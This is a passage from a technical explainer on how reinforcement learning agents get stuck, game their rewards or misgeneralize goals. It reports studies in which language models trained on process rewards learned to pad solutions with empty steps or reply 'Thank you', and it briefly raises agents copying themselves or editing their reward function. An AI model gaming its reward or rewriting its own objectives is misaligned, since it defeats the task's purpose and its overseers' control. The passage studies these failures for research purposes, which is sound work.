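A model that guesses one half for every pixel has an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The agent with the prediction-error bonus had therefore learned nothing useful about the left half. After the first few thousand steps, it spent almost all its time among the random pictures.

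One remedy is to reward the agent for improvement in the model's predictions. The total reward from a learnable picture is then limited to the initial error minus the final one, because the intermediate errors cancel as the potentials did. Random pictures should give no reward on average because the model never gets better at predicting them.

Improvement is hard to measure, which may be why the third bonus in the table did worse than random moves. Suppose a pixel is 0 or 1 at random in each picture and the model predicts 0.5. The pixel turns out to be 1, and the model adjusts its prediction to 0.55. Its error on that picture falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent gets a bonus of 0.05 even though the next picture is as unpredictable as before.

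Bhaskara and Wang instead train a second network to estimate how much error will remain in each place once the model has learned all it can. The agent's bonus is the current error minus this estimate. The second network only has to learn how unpredictable a place is, not what it looks like. After about 400 steps, its estimates for the random half were within 5% of the true noise. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random moves. However, the grid is a very simple test, and random moves do well in it because there are no obstacles.

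In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) tested a related method in more complex environments. A second network predicts the error that the previous version of the model would have made, and the bonus is this prediction minus the current model's error. In one test, an agent explored the possible positions and speeds of a car in a valley. In the noisy version, it could also choose an action that froze the car and produced a random observation.

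| Bonus | Explored without noise | Explored with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in prediction | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced coverage by 12% with the improvement bonus and by 33 to 86% with the other six methods. But four of those six explored more than the improvement bonus did when there was no noise. In a three-dimensional maze, the agent with the improvement bonus reached about 1,348 of 2,176 places on average across three noise conditions, 7.6% more than with the next best method.

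### Process rewards that favour needless steps

Language models can also learn to repeat steps that earn reward without making progress. Researchers can use a process reward model's scores in training as well as in search, by adding them to the reward. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this made a small model much worse at maths. The model learned to write many short steps that were correct or harmless but didn't help solve the problem, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji.

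In this setup, a correct answer earned 5 and each step earned its score, which could be almost 1, so six needless steps scoring 0.9 each earned more than solving the problem. In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It began with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and collected a total reward of 146, which takes more than 140 steps.

Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. The first subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to 0. A bad step still loses reward, but an extra good one gains nothing. The second replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one:

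reward for step k = score of step k − score of step k + 1.

Each step earns its own score minus the next step's, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last earns no process reward. The rewards from step k onwards therefore add up to the score of step k, however many steps follow. Suppose every step scores 0.9. Adding ten needless steps to a three-step solution raises the plain sum of scores from 2.7 to 11.7, but the sum of differences stays at 0.9. Unlike potential-based shaping, this method can still change which solution earns the most, because the model gets more credit for steps that the scorer rates highly.

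| Reward in training | Accuracy on competition maths |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and step scores | 11.2% |
| With scores capped at zero | 30.3% |
| With differences between scores | 30.7% |
| With both fixes | 31.4% |

The fixes prevented the damage, but the scores then improved the model by less than one percentage point over learning from correct answers alone. Simpler remedies were less reliable. In tests on artificial solutions, a repetitive solution could still earn a higher reward than a correct one even with a fixed penalty for each step. We would expect this whenever the penalty is smaller than the score for a needless step.

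*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum of the step scores with the lowest score. When researchers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they often judge each solution by its worst step, but in training they normally add the scores up. Under the new rule, each step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get nothing, so extra steps can't raise the total.

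The test used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% on five maths benchmarks before training. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had dropped to about 30%. The model had learned to write about how it would approach a problem without solving it. With the lowest score, the best version of the model reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% achieved by training only on whether final answers were correct.

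But training on the lowest score also failed around training step 270, when the process rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Since every additional step in a response is another chance of a low score, this rule can favour writing almost nothing. The model learned to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response. The scorer rated these highly because its score for each step did not reflect whether a solution followed.

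Checking the final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure and raised the average to 53.3%. But in another run with doubled process rewards, the model began writing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Treating a means as an end

OpenAI suggested that human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, but a reward function learned from human choices can also create a loop. Suppose somebody chooses vegetables to stay healthy. A learner that assumes they simply like vegetables assigns the reward to vegetables instead of to health. A cue can gain value in an agent's estimates without being rewarded, but here the value becomes part of the reward itself.

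*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* analyses this using an environment with three states. The *common state* gives a reward of 0, the *means* gives −1, and the *end* gives a large reward M. In the common state and at the means, the agent can stay or try to move on. An attempt to leave the common state reaches the means with a small probability ε, and an attempt to leave the means always reaches the end. The agent then returns to the common state. The aim is to maximize the average reward per step.

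Always moving on is the best policy. For each visit to the means and the end, the agent spends an average of 1/ε steps in the common state, so its average reward is

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε).

With ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, this is about 9.8. The worst policy goes to the means and stays there, averaging −1.

The means has a high value, though, because the end is only one step away. The table gives each state's value relative to the common state. The last column shows a learned reward that is 95% true reward and 5% value.

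| State | True reward | Relative value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 979.4 | 48.0 |
| End | 1,000 | 990.2 | 999.5 |

The learned reward is still far higher for the end than for the means. But an agent that stays at the means collects 48.0 per step, while one that keeps moving on averages only 10.3 because it spends most of its time in the common state. The agent therefore stays at the means forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step. In this example, any share of value above about 1.1% causes this.

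The paper's first theorem generalizes the example. For any fixed share of value β, however small, the agent ends up with the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε small enough. The extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that ε < β/3 and M > 9/β² are sufficient. For β = 0.05, these conditions require ε below about 0.017 and M above 3,600, although the agent in the example above fails with a much smaller M. In any one environment, where ε and M are fixed, a small enough share does no harm.

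The second theorem shows how value can get into a learned reward. Suppose people compare two moves from the same state, and their preference depends on the reward so far plus the value, V*, of the state each move leads to. A common learning method assumes that preferences depend only on the rewards. The starting state's reward is the same for both moves and cancels out, so the method can fit the choices only by giving the next states rewards that differ by exactly as much as their values. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant.

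The third theorem applies this to the three states. The agent stays at the means whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²).

With ε = 0.01, this holds for any M above about 1.01, so the end doesn't need to be especially rewarding. If people compare longer sequences, the learned reward mixes reward and value, which is less extreme but can still trap the agent.

The learned reward gives the agent the full value of its state on every step, so the agent can keep collecting that value by staying put. This doesn't contradict the advice to use V* as a potential, because potential-based shaping rewards changes in V* instead.

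The paper suggests that an environment is vulnerable when the agent can't visit highly rewarding states often but can easily stay in or return to states with high value and low reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder instead of continuing. In another game, Private Eye, an agent moved left and right below a suspect's window without catching the suspect. The paper attributes this partly to a different error, a learned reward for almost catching the suspect.

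The first and third theorems cover only the three-state example, and real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. Still, the paper describes how the same problem could arise in practice with an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and then builds up to longer periods. If the system learned its reward from choices between therapists' transcripts, it might earn a reward for each short success. A cured patient would stop coming, so the system could earn more by repeating the one-minute exercise and never moving on to a longer one.

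## How wandering differs from specification gaming and reward hacking

The therapist that never moves past the one-minute exercise and the robot that paces around a false peak both stop making progress. But the therapist is earning the reward it was trained on, while the robot is earning nothing, so they need different fixes.

### What the terms cover

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead. They blame such behaviour on the specification rather than on the learning algorithm. They also count the training environment and any extra rewards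 as part of the specification, so exploiting a badly designed novelty bonus also counts as specification gaming.

Many researchers use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for the same thing, but usage varies. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) links reward hacking to what a model learns in training, and studies specification gaming as the exploitation of a flawed task description after training. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate agents that game a training signal from agents that break constraints their designers took for granted, and note that their categories overlap. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and closely related terms for reward hacking.

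Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming because an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on, whereas an agent that exploits a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward. They also distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible in new conditions. Their definition requires both a low reward and behaviour that their statistical test classifies as goal-directed.

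Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions. Suppose an agent in a maze walks to a misplaced lamp, but could not have reached the exit anyway. Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability.

Byrnes draws the distinction differently in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He points out that an agent that plans ahead judges its plans by its learned value function, not by the reward, and he relates goal misgeneralization to the gap between the two. Under this usage, an agent that plans its way to a false peak could also be a case of goal misgeneralization.

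But goal misgeneralization doesn't need a value estimate. Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The model had apparently picked up the goal of asking a question first, with no reward or critic involved.

### Two reward functions, or one reward and an estimate

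Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement under one reward and makes things worse under the other.

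The delivery robot's written reward is 1 for entering cell 0, and its designer's intended reward is 1 for entering it with the parcel. With γ = 0.9, two policies show that these rewards are hackable.

| Policy from cell 10 | Return as written | Return as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the parcel, but take one step back on the way | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Drop the parcel and go straight to the goal | 0.39 | 0 |

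This calculation contains no value estimate, so the two rewards would be hackable even if nobody ever trained a robot on them. A value error, by contrast, is the difference between an estimate and the true value under a single reward function. If the designer fixed the reward to match the intention exactly, it would no longer be hackable, but a robot with a false peak at cell 6 would still pace there. The boat that circles for points could do so even with perfect value estimates.

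Hackability is also very common. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can use any policy, including ones that act partly at random, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies. When the choice of policies is limited, other pairs can be unhackable too. Suppose a robot chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone is safe, because no set of rooms can score higher on it than another set and be worse overall. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it favours cleaning only the attic over cleaning both other rooms.

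Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking, so to diagnose a particular agent we need a definition of hacking itself. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) say that a policy change induces reward hacking if it raises the return under the reward as written but lowers the return under the reward as intended.

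*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead compares the agent with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and defines reward hacking as when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This threshold is usable, but a badly trained agent can fall below it without exploiting anything. To tell the boat from the pacing robot, we also have to check how much proxy reward the agent earned.

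### Three measurements

Reward earned, reward predicted and distance to the intended goal together separate most cases.

| Failure | Example | Reward earned | Reward predicted | Distance to intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value error | Robot pacing around cell 6 | None | Well above what it earns | Stops falling |
| Specification gaming | Boat circling in the lagoon | High | High and roughly correct | Stops falling |
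| Goal misgeneralization | CoinRun agent running past the coin | Low | High at the end of the level, with or without a coin | Rises once it has passed the coin |
| Capture by a bonus | Agent watching random pictures | High, but only from the bonus | High and roughly correct if it includes the bonus | Stops falling |

The predictions for the boat and the agent watching random pictures are what we would expect from a well-trained estimate. The second agent's goal was to learn to predict the other half of its grid, so its "distance" from that goal is its remaining prediction error on that half.

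An evaluator has to compare the agent's prediction at a state with the reward it later receives from that state. If an agent's estimates are all zero and it never finds the goal, its predictions exactly match the reward it receives. Low predictions and low reward therefore suggest a flat estimate rather than a false peak.

We need to record bonuses separately from the task reward. If we added them together, the last row would look just like specification gaming, which it is under Krakovna and colleagues' broad definition.

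### Four tests

The measurements describe what an agent is doing, but changing its circumstances gives better evidence of the cause.

We can run a policy known to reach the goal, such as a scripted route, and compare its return with the agent's under the reward as written. If the agent earns at least as much, the reward doesn't favour going to the goal, and better value estimates won't help. If the agent earns less, that points to a value error or goal misgeneralization. The comparison must use the same discount and time limit as training, and should be repeated without any bonuses.

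This test misses agents that exploit a faulty reward clumsily. Skalse and colleagues note that known cases of reward hacking are not all optimal for the proxy, so an agent might earn less than the scripted route even though a better version of the same loop would earn more. Poor motor skills can also lower an agent's return. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) allows for this by comparing an agent's performance with the best it could do with its abilities. Suppose a robot that drops things could complete at most 60% of its deliveries, and random actions would complete 10%. If it completes 35%, it is halfway between random performance and its best, and lack of skill explains only part of its failure.

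Replacing the learned estimate with sampled outcomes, as VinePPO does, tests for value errors more directly. The agent then picks the action with the highest average return across sampled attempts. If it reaches the goal, the learned estimates were causing the wandering, but if it still circles, the reward may favour circling.

In *Searching Beyond the Data* (2026), a program that picked teams for a computer game searched once with its learned values and once with the true values from a simulated world. It scored 1.6 points lower on average with the learned values. This loss vanished in worlds built from the same kind of network as the estimate, where the estimate could represent the true values. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a less exact version of the test, in which replacing a misleading distance measure with a learned critic fixed failures that more search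 had not fixed. Those failures therefore came from the guidance rather than the amount of search.

The result depends on which policy finishes the sampled attempts. If it is the agent's own wandering policy, every action may earn 0, and the test will find no difference. The test can also fail to change anything if the agent doesn't use its estimate to choose actions. The CoinRun agent's actor, for example, ran past the place its critic rated highest.

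If we suspect that an agent is following a cue, we can move the cue and leave the reward where it was. An agent that follows the cue has learned to approach it, and one that returns to the old place has probably learned something about the place. But objects have several features, and an agent could be following any of them. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about lines or yellow things, which the training reward did not distinguish.

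*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even so, moving the cue can rule out some explanations, which is often enough to decide what to repair.

Finally, we can train the agent for longer on the same reward. A value error should shrink, while an agent that games its reward should earn more of it without getting closer to the intended goal. If the problem is goal misgeneralization, the outcome depends on whether training includes situations where following the cue doesn't lead to the goal.

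In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned rewards for apples and could collect shields against monsters. It trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes did not have this problem. More 25-step episodes would have helped little, because they hardly ever included time without monsters.

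A value error can also persist through longer training, for instance when the estimator can't represent the right values or the agent never visits the states that would correct the error. And an agent trained on a proxy reward may get better before it gets worse. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

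### An agent circling in a maze

Suppose an agent in a maze keeps walking round a loop of eight cells. The exit is 20 moves away and gives a reward of 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A checkpoint on the loop gives a reward of 1. A green lamp hangs over the loop, and in training a green lamp always hung over the exit.

Going straight to the exit earns 10 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 8.3. If the checkpoint pays on every lap and the agent reaches it on every eighth move, circling forever earns

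0.99⁷ / (1 − 0.99⁸) ≈ 12.1.

In that case, the reward favours circling and the designer should change it. If the checkpoint gives a reward only once, circling yields about 0.9, so the agent is failing as measured by its own reward.

A time limit complicates the first case. If each attempt lasts 60 moves, circling throughout earns only 5.2, less than the 8.3 for going straight to the exit. Circling five times and then leaving would earn 9.5, more than either. The agent that circles throughout is therefore exploiting a faulty reward and also misjudging when to stop.

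Now suppose the checkpoint gives its reward only once and the agent has already passed it. At the junction where the agent should leave the loop, we sample the outcomes of both choices. If a scripted policy finishes each attempt, leaving now is worth 8.3 and leaving after another lap is worth 7.6, so an agent using these values would leave. The learned estimate therefore caused the looping. If the agent's own policy had finished the attempts, it would have returned to the loop every time and both choices would have scored 0.

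Next we move the lamp to a distant corridor. If the agent stays on its old loop, its error is probably tied to the place. If it walks directly to the lamp and starts circling there, the lamp is attracting it.

If the agent trains for longer in this maze, its value estimate for the loop should fall until it leaves. More training in the original mazes would not help us diagnose the behavior, because the lamp marks the exit there. If the agent learns to leave this loop but walks to the lamp again in the next maze, then it went to the lamp because of goal misgeneralization and stayed there because of a value error.

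### When the value estimate becomes the proxy

The distinction between a faulty reward and a faulty estimate is less clear when an agent searches hard. As in guided search, the more options an agent compares, the more likely it is to pick one that its estimate badly overrates. The reward is still correct, but the search optimizes the estimate, so the estimate has become the proxy. We can then apply Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, with the estimate in place of the proxy return.

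Suppose the true values of an agent's options are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its frozen estimate is exact except for one option in a thousand, which is worthless but which the agent rates at 2.

| Options compared | Average estimate of the chosen option | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |

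More search helps at first, because the agent finds better ordinary options. After that, it mostly finds options that the estimate overrates. The estimated value keeps rising while the true value falls, as with a hacked reward.

*Shape Your Body* (2026) reports a similar problem in a search for better robot designs guided by a frozen critic. The critic seemed accurate on average across designs, but it overestimated the ones the search found. The paper attributes this to the search exploiting particular regions of the design space, so good average accuracy did little to prevent the overestimates.

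The damage isn't inevitable. In *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a language model searched for solutions using a learned critic. On two benchmarks, one measure of performance peaked before the largest search budget, but the average over all 902 problems improved with every budget increase. The errors in *Searching Beyond the Data* also had a different effect from those in the table. They made the search miss good teams, but it didn't overestimate the teams it chose, so checking for inflated predictions would not have revealed the loss.

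*VPFlow* (2026), which plans with learned values, suggests penalizing uncertain predictions to keep a search from exploiting them. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) uses such a penalty in robot control, scoring each option by the average of ten critics' estimates minus half their standard deviation. If the estimates for a bad option average 2 with a standard deviation of 3, its score drops to 0.5, below a good option for which every estimate is 0.9. The penalty does not detect errors that all ten critics share.

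*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set their own targets and may wrongly believe they can reach them. The paper argues that correcting these beliefs reduces both capability failures and goal failures, because the agent judges its abilities better and is less likely to choose a bad target.

### Using a value estimate to block reward hacking

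Opryshko and colleagues turn the relationship round and use a value estimate to protect an agent from a faulty reward. The agent first learns from data that contains no reward hacking. After that, whenever it receives a reward that differs enough from what it expected, it decides whether to learn from the experience:

1. It makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
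2. It predicts the return of each copy's policy by adding up the expected rewards for the next n steps and a value estimate for what follows. It uses its present estimates for both copies.
3. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high.

In one test, the agent's task was to push a box upwards. A new cell gave 5 points, but the highest-scoring way to use it also pushed the box down. An ordinary agent learned to collect the points. The protected agent predicted that learning from them would lead to a policy it currently rated lower, so it discarded the experience. When the designers moved the 5 points to a place where collecting them didn't interfere with the task, the protected agent accepted them.

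Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the protected agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with the checks.

If the predicted returns of both copies are within ε of their true returns, the agent never accepts an experience that would lower its true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. When the agent can simulate its moves exactly, ε is at most

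ε_R(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿε_Q,

where ε_R is the largest error in a predicted reward and ε_Q the largest error in a value estimate. With γ = 0.99, n = 100, ε_R = 0.01 and ε_Q = 1, this comes to about 1.0, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 2.0 for each accepted experience. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real losses to be smaller, because errors common to both copies largely cancel out.

A wrong estimate, however, can make the agent reject the experience that would correct it. Suppose the pacing robot gives moves at its false peak a value of 5 and has never seen a reward at the goal. A random detour then takes it to the goal, where it receives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and n = 10, it scores the copy that keeps pacing at 0.9¹⁰ × 5, or about 1.7. It scores a copy that has learned to go to the goal at 0, because the robot still expects no reward there. So it discards the experience and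 keeps pacing. The guarantee doesn't help because, with an error of 1.7, it covers only improvements above 3.5, and reaching the goal is worth about 0.6.

Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a bad initial estimate can entrench bad preferences. If an agent had already learned to value the boat's targets, for example, the method would not stop it from circling. In the box task, the method gave no protection without initial training, but with 300 steps of training it worked in all ten runs, even though most of these agents hadn't yet learned the best policy. As with greedy action, the estimates didn't need to be accurate as long as they ranked the alternatives correctly.

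Laidlaw and colleagues propose a simpler alternative, which is to penalize an agent for straying from a trusted policy. Opryshko and colleagues found that in all ten runs of one grid world, no penalty strength ranked the best policy above both the trusted policy and the hacking one. In such a case, a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking also prevents the agent from improving.

### Incompetence or concealment

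Researchers disagree about how much wandering matters for safety. Langosco and colleagues describe the risks of capability failures as accidents due to incompetence. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. Training also tends to reduce wandering but increase specification gaming. Better value estimates remove false peaks, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that a better algorithm may exploit a slight misspecification that a weaker one would miss.

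*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) provides a useful standard for comparing the harm. Its baseline is the value that would result if nobody deployed the agent, and it measures catastrophe by how far the agent undoes existing benefits. The pacing robot leaves the world much as it was, apart from a flat battery and a late parcel. If it knocked over a vase, it would fall below the baseline, but that would hardly be a catastrophe. However, an agent that controls something dangerous can do serious damage just by getting stuck.

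Better training may not eliminate incoherent failures. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) had language models attempt the same tasks at least 30 times and split their errors into bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance, the part that changes. Variance made up a larger share of the errors when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but on the hardest questions the share due to variance stayed the same or grew, although this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

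But variance is a poor measure of wandering. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its mean squared error is 1 − p, of which p(1 − p) is variance, so variance makes up a share p of the error. A robot that gets stuck at the same false peak every time has p = 0. By this measure its failure is pure bias, like that of an agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal. The results are good evidence that models fail unpredictably on long tasks, but they can't be used to estimate how often models get stuck.

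The opposing argument is that incompetence can hide what an agent would do if it were more capable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a world model and a learned reward model. A better world model should reduce the agent's capability failures, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will then plan more competently for the wrong goal. For example, the reward record of Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent looked fine until the agent became skilled enough to cut down nearly all the trees.

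Byrnes's exception for mistakes that an agent can't undo also applies here. If an agent's value estimate favours a plan to copy itself elsewhere or edit its own reward function, the estimate may fall only after the agent has acted, which is too late to prevent the action. This argument is about agents that can make and carry out such plans, and the pacing robot can't.

Wandering doesn't show that an agent has a hidden goal, either. The pacing robot's reward is correct, and the robot delivers the parcel once the false peak in its value estimate is gone. The case for a hidden goal is strong only with separate evidence of a faulty reward or a misleading cue. The maze agent is an example, since it would be just as attracted to lamps if it were freed from its loop.

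Wandering undermines the evidence from safety tests. If an agent gets stuck before it has a chance to exploit its reward or follow the wrong cue, the test hasn't measured whether it would. A designer who fixes the value estimates should therefore repeat the return comparison and move the cues again, because an agent that passed those tests while stuck may fail them once it no longer gets stuck.
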